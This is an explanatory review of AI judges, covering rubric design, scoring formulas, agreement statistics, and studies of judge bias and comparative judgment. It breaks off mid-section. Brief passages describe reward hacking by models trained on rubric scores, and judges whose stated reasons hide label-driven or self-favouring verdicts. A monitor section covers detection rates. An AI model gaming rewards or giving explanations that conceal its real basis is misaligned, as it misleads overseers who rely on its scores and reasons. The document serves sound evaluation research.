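# Explicit and Implicit Evaluation Criteria in AI Judges

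## What makes an AI judge's criteria explicit?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies outputs or actions, usually those of another model. Developers use one when a task has no answer key. An ordinary program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot assess whether legal advice is sound or a summary is fair, and paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of the practice, found that verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

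AI judges now do three kinds of work. On benchmarks they mark answers. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had a judge check 20 chat models' replies to 1,100 questions in law and finance. In training they supply the reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In oversight they monitor a model's actions or reasoning and flag misbehaviour. A bad verdict does more harm in training, where it alters the model itself, than on a benchmark, where it misleads a reader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges in rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions, and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the trained model's quality.

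A criterion is one stated requirement against which a judge checks an output, and a rubric is a written set of criteria, often with weights or descriptions of score levels. Criteria are explicit when someone wrote them down before judging and left them open to inspection. Implicit criteria affect the verdict without being written down, and even a judge with a long rubric can have them. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for comparing answers told the judge to disregard length. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer above the original 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

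### A short history

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where it turns a marker's tacit sense of quality into standards that other markers can reproduce. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) used about ten plain-language principles to train a harmless assistant, with a model choosing the better of two answers according to a principle. Two widely copied judging methods followed in 2023. G-Eval scores text on separate dimensions of quality, and Zheng and colleagues wrote judge prompts for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Rubrics written for a single prompt became common in 2025. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, and PRBench added 19,356 criteria in law and finance. The same year,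 *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues) used such rubrics as a training signal. In much of the work of 2026, models also write the rubrics. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, derives a new rubric for each pair of answers from the differences between them.

Chen and colleagues describe MT-Bench as a step towards explicit criteria, but their classification of rubrics lists it as an example of holistic judging, which does not break quality into parts. Both descriptions are correct, because "explicit" covers several decisions that designers make independently.

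### Three separate choices

One decision is whether to declare criteria, and in how much detail. The default MT-Bench prompt declares its criteria only briefly, naming six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) without defining or weighting them. A PRBench rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria for a single question, each a statement that is either true or false of the answer. In one finance question, a criterion worth 10 points requires the answer to define the liquidity ratio by its formula. The experts who wrote these rubrics had to make each criterion cover only one thing and include everything a marker would need.

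Another decision is whether the judge gives a verdict on each criterion (per-criterion judging) or one overall verdict (holistic judging). A holistic judge can still use an explicit rubric, though people often assume it has none. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer, and used these rubrics in two ways. Under "explicit aggregation", the judge answers yes or no to each criterion and a formula combines the answers. Under "implicit aggregation", the judge reads the entire rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Both methods state the criteria explicitly, and "implicit" refers only to the rule for combining them. The comparison also included a judge with no rubric, which also gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

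In per-criterion judging, the judge can receive the criteria together or one at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) put all the criteria for a prompt into one request and had the judge return a list of verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of evaluation, sends a separate request for each criterion so that the judgment of one does not affect the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this concern some support, reporting that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the same request, even when the answer under review stays the same.

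Designers also choose whether the judge scores one output at a time or picks the better of two, which is called comparative judgment. Zheng and colleagues tried both and described the trade-off. Comparing pairs reveals small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 comparisons per question. Separate scoring takes fewer judgments, but the scores are likely to change more when the judge model is replaced. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict on a pair. When the answers were deliberately similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

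These choices combine freely, as the set-ups described so far show.

| Set-up | Criteria in front of the judge | Form of the verdict | Outputs seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, comparison prompt | Six named factors | One overall choice | Two |
| Zheng and colleagues, grading prompt | The same six factors | One rating, 1 to 10 | One |
| Bai and colleagues | A written principle | One overall choice | Two |
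| Gunjal and colleagues, no rubric | None | One rating, 1 to 10 | One |
| Gunjal and colleagues, implicit aggregation | 7 to 20 specific criteria | One rating, 1 to 10 | One |
| Gunjal and colleagues, explicit aggregation | 7 to 20 specific criteria | Yes or no on each | One |

### From verdicts to a score

Per-criterion judging needs a rule that turns a list of verdicts into a number. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, desired properties have positive weights and undesired ones have negative weights. The score adds the weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the undesired ones that it avoids, then divides by the sum of all absolute weights:

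score = (Σ w·g over desired criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesired criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds the property in the answer and 0 otherwise. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the signs that call for a doctor, 3 for giving a dose by body weight and 2 for mentioning fluids. Recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for feverish children, has a weight of minus 4. The absolute weights add up to 14. An answer that names the warning signs and mentions fluids but leaves out the dose earns 5 + 2 = 7 points. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 7/14 = 0.50. Otherwise, it gains 4 points for avoiding that fault and scores 11/14 = 0.79.

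Other benchmarks calculate scores differently. PRBench's main score follows HealthBench's method, which adds up the signed weights and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. The answer with aspirin then scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.30, and the one without it scores 0.70. A blank reply scores 0 under this rule but 4/14 = 0.29 under the formula above, because it recommends nothing harmful. The PRBench score also depends on how a criterion is worded. If an editor rewrites "recommends aspirin, minus 4" as "avoids aspirin, plus 4", the score of the same bad answer rises from 0.30 to 0.50, although neither the answer nor the standard has changed. Akyürek and colleagues noticed this problem and also report a "min-normalised" score, which removes it and gives the same value as the formula above. Benchmarks also treat negative scores differently. An answer that only mentions fluids and recommends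 aspirin scores −0.20 under the PRBench rule. PRBench includes that value in the model's average and changes only a negative average to zero, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch change each answer's negative score to zero separately.

All these versions miss errors that their criteria don't cover. If the answer added the false claim that any fever above 39°C needs antibiotics, its score would stay at 0.50 or 0.79, because no criterion mentions that claim. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) states that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. A holistic judge could lower the answer's rating if it noticed the false claim, but a reader who saw only the rating would not learn why it fell.

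Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking whether statements were true or to keeping something out. They explain, persuasively, that a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a good answer but not every way in which an answer might mislead. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover some of what is missing, but it would give the judge the kind of broad, difficult question that rubrics are meant to break up.

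The weights in a rubric are also value judgments. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to someone asking how to get to campus. One offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost; the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first meets the criteria for options and cost, and the second meets those for decisiveness and brevity. If options and cost are weighted 0.35 each and the other two criteria 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A rubric that lists the four criteria without weights therefore does not determine which answer is better. A judge that picks a winner anyway has chosen the trade-off itself, which the paper calls "silent value completion".

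### Written down, applied, open to checking

Someone who calls an AI judge's criteria explicit may mean that a person wrote them down, that the judge applies them, or that an outsider can check that it does. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people often treat the first as proof of the other two.

Producing the document is enough to show that a judge's criteria are written down, but finding out whether the judge applies them takes an experiment. Pan and colleagues tested this cleanly by removing the hard part, reading the answers. They gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the correct verdict on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to withhold a verdict. The rule forbade counting which answer won on more criteria. All six models correctly handled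 all 2,855 pairs in which the criteria did not conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner anyway, in 9% of cases for the best model and 81% for the worst. In 577 cases a model kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and each time it had picked the answer that won on more criteria, even though the rule forbade choosing that way.

That is a failure to apply a written rule, and better reasoning largely prevents it. With step-by-step reasoning, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments on a related test. But reasoning cannot supply a rule that is missing from the rubric. The researchers gave a much stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, ordinary answers and a rubric without a trade-off rule. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it did not state the premise that decided its judgment.

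A company can write a careful rubric and use a judge that follows it faithfully, but if it publishes neither the rubric nor the verdicts, nobody else can confirm this. At a minimum, an outsider needs the criteria, the weights, the prompt, the identity of the judge model and the outputs it judged. A verdict on each criterion also helps a great deal, because it shows where a score came from. Written reasons help less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch require the judge to explain every verdict, but they warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact and cannot replace human review. Outsiders can also learn something about a judge that has no published criteria by altering outputs and seeing how the verdicts change, as in the padded-list test for length.

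### Why overseers want explicit criteria, and what worries them

Bai and colleagues made the classic case for declaring criteria. They argue that developers of a general AI system cannot avoid choosing some principles to govern it, even if those principles stay "hidden or implicit". Developers had usually trained on tens of thousands of human preference labels instead. Companies often kept those labels private, and publishing them would have helped little, because no one can read that many separate choices and summarize their combined effect. A regulator or a critic can read and dispute a list of ten principles, and developers can revise it without collecting a new set of labels.

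Separate verdicts on each requirement show a developer which one an answer failed, and so what to fix. They also show which requirements judges disagree on, a detail that a single overall rating would hide. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges mark the same research reports, the judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about listing items or depth.

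The most serious worry about explicit criteria is probably that a rubric may be incomplete. Expert review does not remove this worry. Independent specialists endorsed 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, which is good evidence that those criteria are sound but hardly any evidence about whether others are missing. People may also change their minds about what matters once they start reading outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. And a model trained on rubric scores can learn to score higher without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

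Judges also interpret the same declared criteria differently. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several models identical rubrics and instructions, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of a panel of three leading models. On medical questions, the open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62%, and nearly all of its errors were points it gave that the panel did not. A score from a published rubric therefore means little without the judge's name. A decimal figure and a long list of criteria can also make a verdict look more settled than it is.

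### Measuring agreement

Most studies test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts or of other judges, and three statistics recur.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, but kappa was only 0.53, which implies that they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. The natural comparison for an AI judge's agreement with humans is how well humans agree with each other. On PRBench, the best AI judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, while the experts reached 0.59 with each other. The figure of more than 80% for GPT-4 in 2023 was raw agreement, not corrected for chance.

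A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures whether two judges put outputs in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't measure how high the scores are. In a test on 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores, but its scores were too high by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a judge is useful for choosing between models but unreliable for deciding whether a model meets a fixed threshold.

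AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent action. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If one action in a thousand is misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions will raise about eleven false alarms for every true one.

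## Do judges decide by the criteria and reasons they state?

Agreement statistics such as kappa do not show what a judge bases its verdicts on. A judge may agree with experts most of the time while relying on something that neither its rubric nor its written reasons mention. A test like the one with padded lists can reveal this. Researchers change one feature of the material, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's reasons mention that feature.

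### Judges with few or no criteria

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges given very brief criteria. The prompt asked which of two responses was better overall, "considering correctness and clarity", and requested a short reason. Below the responses, the researchers added an invented label for each, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked again. Other labels described the response's author as human or a language model, educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, and Black or white. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions on Reddit and 100 pairs of creative texts.

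The verdict shift is how much more often a judge chose the first response when that response had the favoured label than when the second response had it. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of verdicts that changed is at least as large as the shift. The acknowledgement rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label.

| Judge | Label | Material | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
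|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative texts | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Creative texts | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Creative texts | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts depended heavily on the dates, but its reasons never mentioned them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often mentioned the date when they judged factual answers, but it still affected their verdicts. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its reasons on factual answers, although ethnicity hardly affected its choices. Someone who audited Qwen3 by reading its reasons would have suspected an ethnicity bias that barely existed and underestimated the very large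 effect of the date.

Dates can be relevant to factual questions, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, and nobody told the judges to ignore the labels. But this defense hardly applies to fiction, where shifts reached 74 points, compared with a maximum of 51 on factual answers. The judges also had to be brief, and a short reason can leave something out without being false, but it still misleads a reader who takes it for the whole explanation.

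All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models are now available, so these rates are not estimates for a judge in use at the end of 2026. Even with these older judges, not every label had a clear effect; gender shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction.

### Does listing criteria keep irrelevant cues out?

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the obvious remedy on pairs of texts with almost nothing to choose between them. A language model wrote two summaries of the same document that differed only in phrasing. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open-weight models then judged 1,000 pairs under three kinds of instruction:

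- a bare request for the better summary, with a tie allowed;
- the same request with four criteria to consider: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency;
- an "evidence lock", under which the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then had to score from those notes alone.

Without labels, Gemma-2-9B called no ties under the bare request, 840 with the four criteria and 937 with the evidence lock. The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older extraction method. With the four criteria, Gemma's ties fell to 215, and it chose the summary with the language-model label 680 times, up from 97. With the evidence lock, it still called 925 ties.

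The list of criteria helped the judge recognise that two texts were equally good, but adding labels could undo most of that benefit. The wording of the labels may not have been the cause. When the researchers swapped the labels, Gemma chose the same summary 683 times, which suggests that adding any labels pushed it towards one side. Either way, the texts had not changed, and none of the four criteria concerned labels.

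Tapwal and colleagues also conclude that judges with listed criteria are more susceptible to labels than judges without any, but their data give little support for this. Without criteria or labels, Gemma already chose the favoured summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs, so labels could add at most 460 choices. With the four criteria, it chose that summary only 97 times before labels were added, so labels could add far more. Once labels were shown, the judge without criteria chose the favoured summary all 1,000 times, which does not suggest that it was resistant to them.

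The evidence lock looks more promising. In a further test, the judges first decided under false labels and then learned the true ones. With the lock, they changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 76% to 85% under the other two instructions. However, a judge that called almost everything a tie would also do well on pairs like these, so resistance to labels is useful only if the judge can still recognise a real difference. The experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results have no confidence intervals.

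### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

When a holistic judge also scores each criterion, researchers can compare those scores with its overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the strength of this link schematic adherence. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, with a rubric of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In one reply, the judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict, always on a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the overall verdicts from the criterion scores:

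o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the criterion scores, β₀ is a constant, β₁ to β₅ are the weights, and ε is the part of the verdict that the formula misses. The share of the variation in verdicts that the formula explains is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. If R² is 1, the criterion scores fully determine the verdict. If it is 0, they do not help to predict it. The researchers also fitted a more flexible formula, which added the squares of the scores and the products of each pair, and they used whichever R² was higher.

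| Judge, without a separate reasoning step | Variation left unexplained | Scores the software could not extract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 0.06% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 60–61% | 1–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87–90% | 13–17% |

Reasoning reduced the unexplained share to 52% for QwQ and 71% for DeepSeek. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges do not apply the rubric as instructed. But a judge could also combine the criteria properly in a way the formula doesn't capture.

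The results rule out one kind of complexity, a fixed rule in which, say, style counts only when an answer is correct. The products of scores in the flexible formula should have picked up much of the effect of such a rule, but that formula explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the simple one.

Weights that change from question to question are a more serious alternative, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. If answer A is more accurate than answer B but duller, a judge might reasonably prefer A on a tax question and B for a birthday poem. The verdicts would be opposite even though the criterion scores were identical, as the prompt intended, but a formula with one set of weights would leave the difference unexplained. The paper defines a version with separate weights for different clusters of questions, which is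 the right kind of check, but the headline figures use a single set.

Failed extraction also adds some noise, because the software recorded a tie when it could not read a score. This may have inflated DeepSeek's figure, but it cannot explain QwQ's, which stayed near 60% even in a setting where under 1% of scores were missing. The five-step scale adds a little more noise, since a rounded verdict cannot match a weighted sum exactly. The unexplained share therefore shows that something other than a fixed combination of the scores affects the verdict, but not how much of it comes from a hidden criterion, noise or legitimate reweighting. The experiment by Pan and colleagues is cleaner evidence that judges can break a rubric's rule, because it supplied the verdict on each criterion and fixed the rule for combining them.

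A high R² would not prove that a judge decides by its stated criteria either. A judge might form one general impression and mark every criterion to match it, which is known as the halo effect, and its criterion scores would then predict the verdict almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the five criteria behaved almost like one, which they call factor collapse. Part of this correlation probably comes from the answers themselves. The models under comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph will do badly on correctness, completeness and style alike. Expert scores for the same answers would help to separate the correlation in the answers from the correlation that the judge adds.

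None of this is visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the judge's verdicts into chess-style ratings, and the criteria then explain 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion makes the results look more orderly than they are. They are probably right to distrust the figure, if only because each set-up compared about a dozen models, and a formula with five adjustable weights can closely fit so few points however the judge decided.

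### How often is the verdict on a single criterion right?

Per-criterion judging avoids the problem of the overall verdict because a formula sets the total, but each separate verdict still has to be correct.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this. Both use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that guesses or passes everything scores 50%.

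*RubricEval* (2026) concentrates on cases that judges dispute. It takes criteria from tests of instruction following and discards every case on which four judges agreed at the first reading. If the four agreed after examining the criterion on its own, the case went into an "easy" set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their arguments, and the case went into a "hard" set if those two reached the same answer. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. o3, which had helped decide the correct answers, scored highest at 85%.

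These figures understate how well judges do on an ordinary rubric, where many criteria are uncontroversial. People agreed with only 85% of a sample of 160 labels from the answer key, so a judge that scores in the mid-80s may be close to the limit of what this benchmark can measure.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people provide all 2,458 labels. They studied long outputs, either research reports or records of everything a coding agent did during a task. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

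| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Human annotators, against the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |

By this measure, the best AI judges of early 2026 check criteria about as accurately as trained people. The result applies to criteria with a definite answer, because the researchers first removed those that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on missing information. They removed only about 6% of the criteria in their sources, but the same filter would remove many more from a rubric for tone or empathy.

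The remaining errors show how judges can apply implicit criteria even when they are given an explicit rubric. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion. At other times it added a requirement that was not in the rubric, such as a particular wording. In a condensed example based on a real case, a user asks a coding assistant for a secret key. The assistant refuses, but reveals a confidential instruction in doing so. The criterion is whether the assistant avoids disclosing its instructions, but the judge answers yes because the assistant kept the key secret, which is a sensible requirement but not the one it was asked to assess.

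Different judges also make different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped between judges by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. The overlap should have been larger if the criteria themselves were the main source of difficulty. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was more lenient on research reports.

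This difference can change a score considerably, but accuracy alone does not show it. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight and an answer meets 10 of them. One judge wrongly passes one criterion and wrongly fails another. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, and its score of 10/20 is correct because the errors cancel. A second judge wrongly passes two criteria and wrongly fails none. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%, but it gives 12/20. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge does not correct this kind of bias. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of repeated votes came from the first three to five, after which the judge's consistent errors remained.

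Writing out reasons can make a judge more accurate, even though those reasons are a poor record of what determined its verdict. *RubricEval* found that when judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict on a single criterion, balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 77% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75% to 82% for GPT-4.1.

### Authorship and wording

A rubric rarely mentions who wrote the output, and a fair judge should not care. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own work even when every criterion is objective. In one experiment they used programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and turned each automatic test into a criterion. The judge had to decide whether a program would pass, and the true result was known. The researchers then calculated

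self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were disproportionately on its own code. On a set of simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

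Strong models' failures might be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all the judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains some of the effect but not all of it. The rest could reflect favouritism or a shared blind spot, since a model may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. Either would distort a benchmark comparison in the same way.

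On HealthBench, where many criteria require interpretation, GPT-5 gave itself a relative advantage of 4.6 points out of 100, measured against a majority vote of five other judges. That could change the ranking of two leading models. Not every judge favored itself, though. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of other models.

The format of the verdict also affected self-preference. On the simpler instructions, open-weight judges given the same criteria in every format favoured their own work much more when choosing between two answers than when checking criteria one by one. When they gave a whole answer a single score, they favoured their own work about as much as when checking each criterion. The lower bias therefore seems to come from judging one answer at a time. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias further but did not eliminate it.

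The wording of the request can also change a verdict. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two short instructions that were meant to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Because judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, the researchers repeated one wording and subtracted:

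effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement when one wording is repeated

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 91.6% of the time when the wording was repeated and 73.6% of the time when it changed, an effect of −18 points. The average effect across judges was also −18 points for coherence, compared with −6 for factual accuracy, −5 for choosing the better response and −3 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the 2 points that Bellibatlu and colleagues regard as meaningful. Coherence still showed the largest effect when the researchers reduced its scale from five ratings to two, so the number of ratings does not fully explain the difference.

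Caution is warranted because no independent rater has confirmed that the paired instructions ask for exactly the same judgment, and because the study used one-line requests, which leave more to interpretation than a detailed rubric would. But even with fixed criteria, an extra instruction about how to read them can change accuracy substantially. When Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely, accuracy on coding records rose by 12 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9 for Kimi K2.6.

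### How far declared criteria close the gap

Stating criteria helps most when each one has a definite answer and a formula combines the verdicts. Anyone with the output can then check a disputed verdict without trusting the judge's explanation. A criterion such as "coherent" helps much less, because the judge must still decide what counts as coherent, and that standard can vary with the model and the phrasing of the request. Even with a precise rubric, who wrote the answer can still influence the judge. Detecting that influence requires experiments that vary the suspected cause, or methods that infer unstated criteria from many verdicts.

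## Do declared criteria bring a judge closer to expert opinion?

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still rank answers differently from an expert if the rubric leaves out something the expert cares about. Many agreement figures don't measure this difference, because the experts mark with the same rubric as the judge. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59, close to the figures that Akyürek and colleagues report for PRBench. This shows that the judge applies the rubric much as the experts do. Testing whether the rubric captures expert opinion requires a standard independent of it, such as an expert's choice between two pieces of work made without the rubric.

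### The theory of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a number on either. Alastair Pollitt and others later applied the idea to marking students' work, using a statistical model to turn many choices between pairs into a single scale. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each piece of work a hidden score θ and assumes that

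P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

If A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, A's score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. If B also beats C in two-thirds of comparisons, the model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) explains that this is why comparing a limited selection of pairs can be enough to place hundreds of items on one scale.

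Supporters of comparison also appeal to tacit knowledge. An experienced lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list beforehand what makes it persuasive. Comparison doesn't require such a list, whereas a rubric directs attention to whatever its author managed to include.

The main reply is that nobody can inspect the reasons behind a preference. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, bases this point on German examination law. Examiners must apply their standard equally to every script, give the essential reasons for a grade, and reconsider it if the candidate raises a substantiated objection. A candidate who learns only that their script lost 14 of its 20 comparisons has nothing specific to object to. Nagl accepts that comparison can rank answers better, but still recommends rubrics as the default wherever someone must be able to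 audit the grade.

These positions are compatible because a method can produce good rankings but poor explanations. For this reason, *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover hypotheses, uses both rubric scores and comparisons. On its scientific tasks, 95% to 98% of the AI judges' rubric scores were 4 or higher on a five-point scale, so they barely separated the stronger models. Comparisons produced a wider spread, so the benchmark uses them to rank models and keeps the rubric scores for diagnosis. But a wider spread is not evidence that the ranking is closer to expert opinion.

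### Thirty legal tasks, judged both ways

*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, and included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers tested which method recovered the intended order of quality.

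For each task, a lawyer read three answers, one from each level, and either scored each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task or chose the better answer in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order of the answers much more closely than their rubric scores did. The mean rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. On single judgments, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while their rubric scores favoured it in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

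The difference looks much larger in the first pair of numbers than in the second because the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' verdicts on a task before checking the order. Lawyers compared each pair of levels an average of 17 times per task. If each comparison is independent and right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore turns modest individual accuracy into a nearly perfect ranking. It cannot do this for a rubric whose expected score does not rise with quality, however many lawyers apply it. The correlation is the relevant figure for a benchmark that collects many judgments per task, and the win rate is the relevant one for someone who will ask one lawyer once.

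The rubrics mostly failed because their criteria did not distinguish better answers from worse ones. About three-quarters of comparisons between answers from different levels on the same criterion were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a termination right, a memo that only names the right earns the same point as one that works out its consequences. The rubrics existed before the experiment, and other rubrics might have done better.

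### How the AI judges did

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight AI judges, and comparison produced the higher win rate for every one of them.

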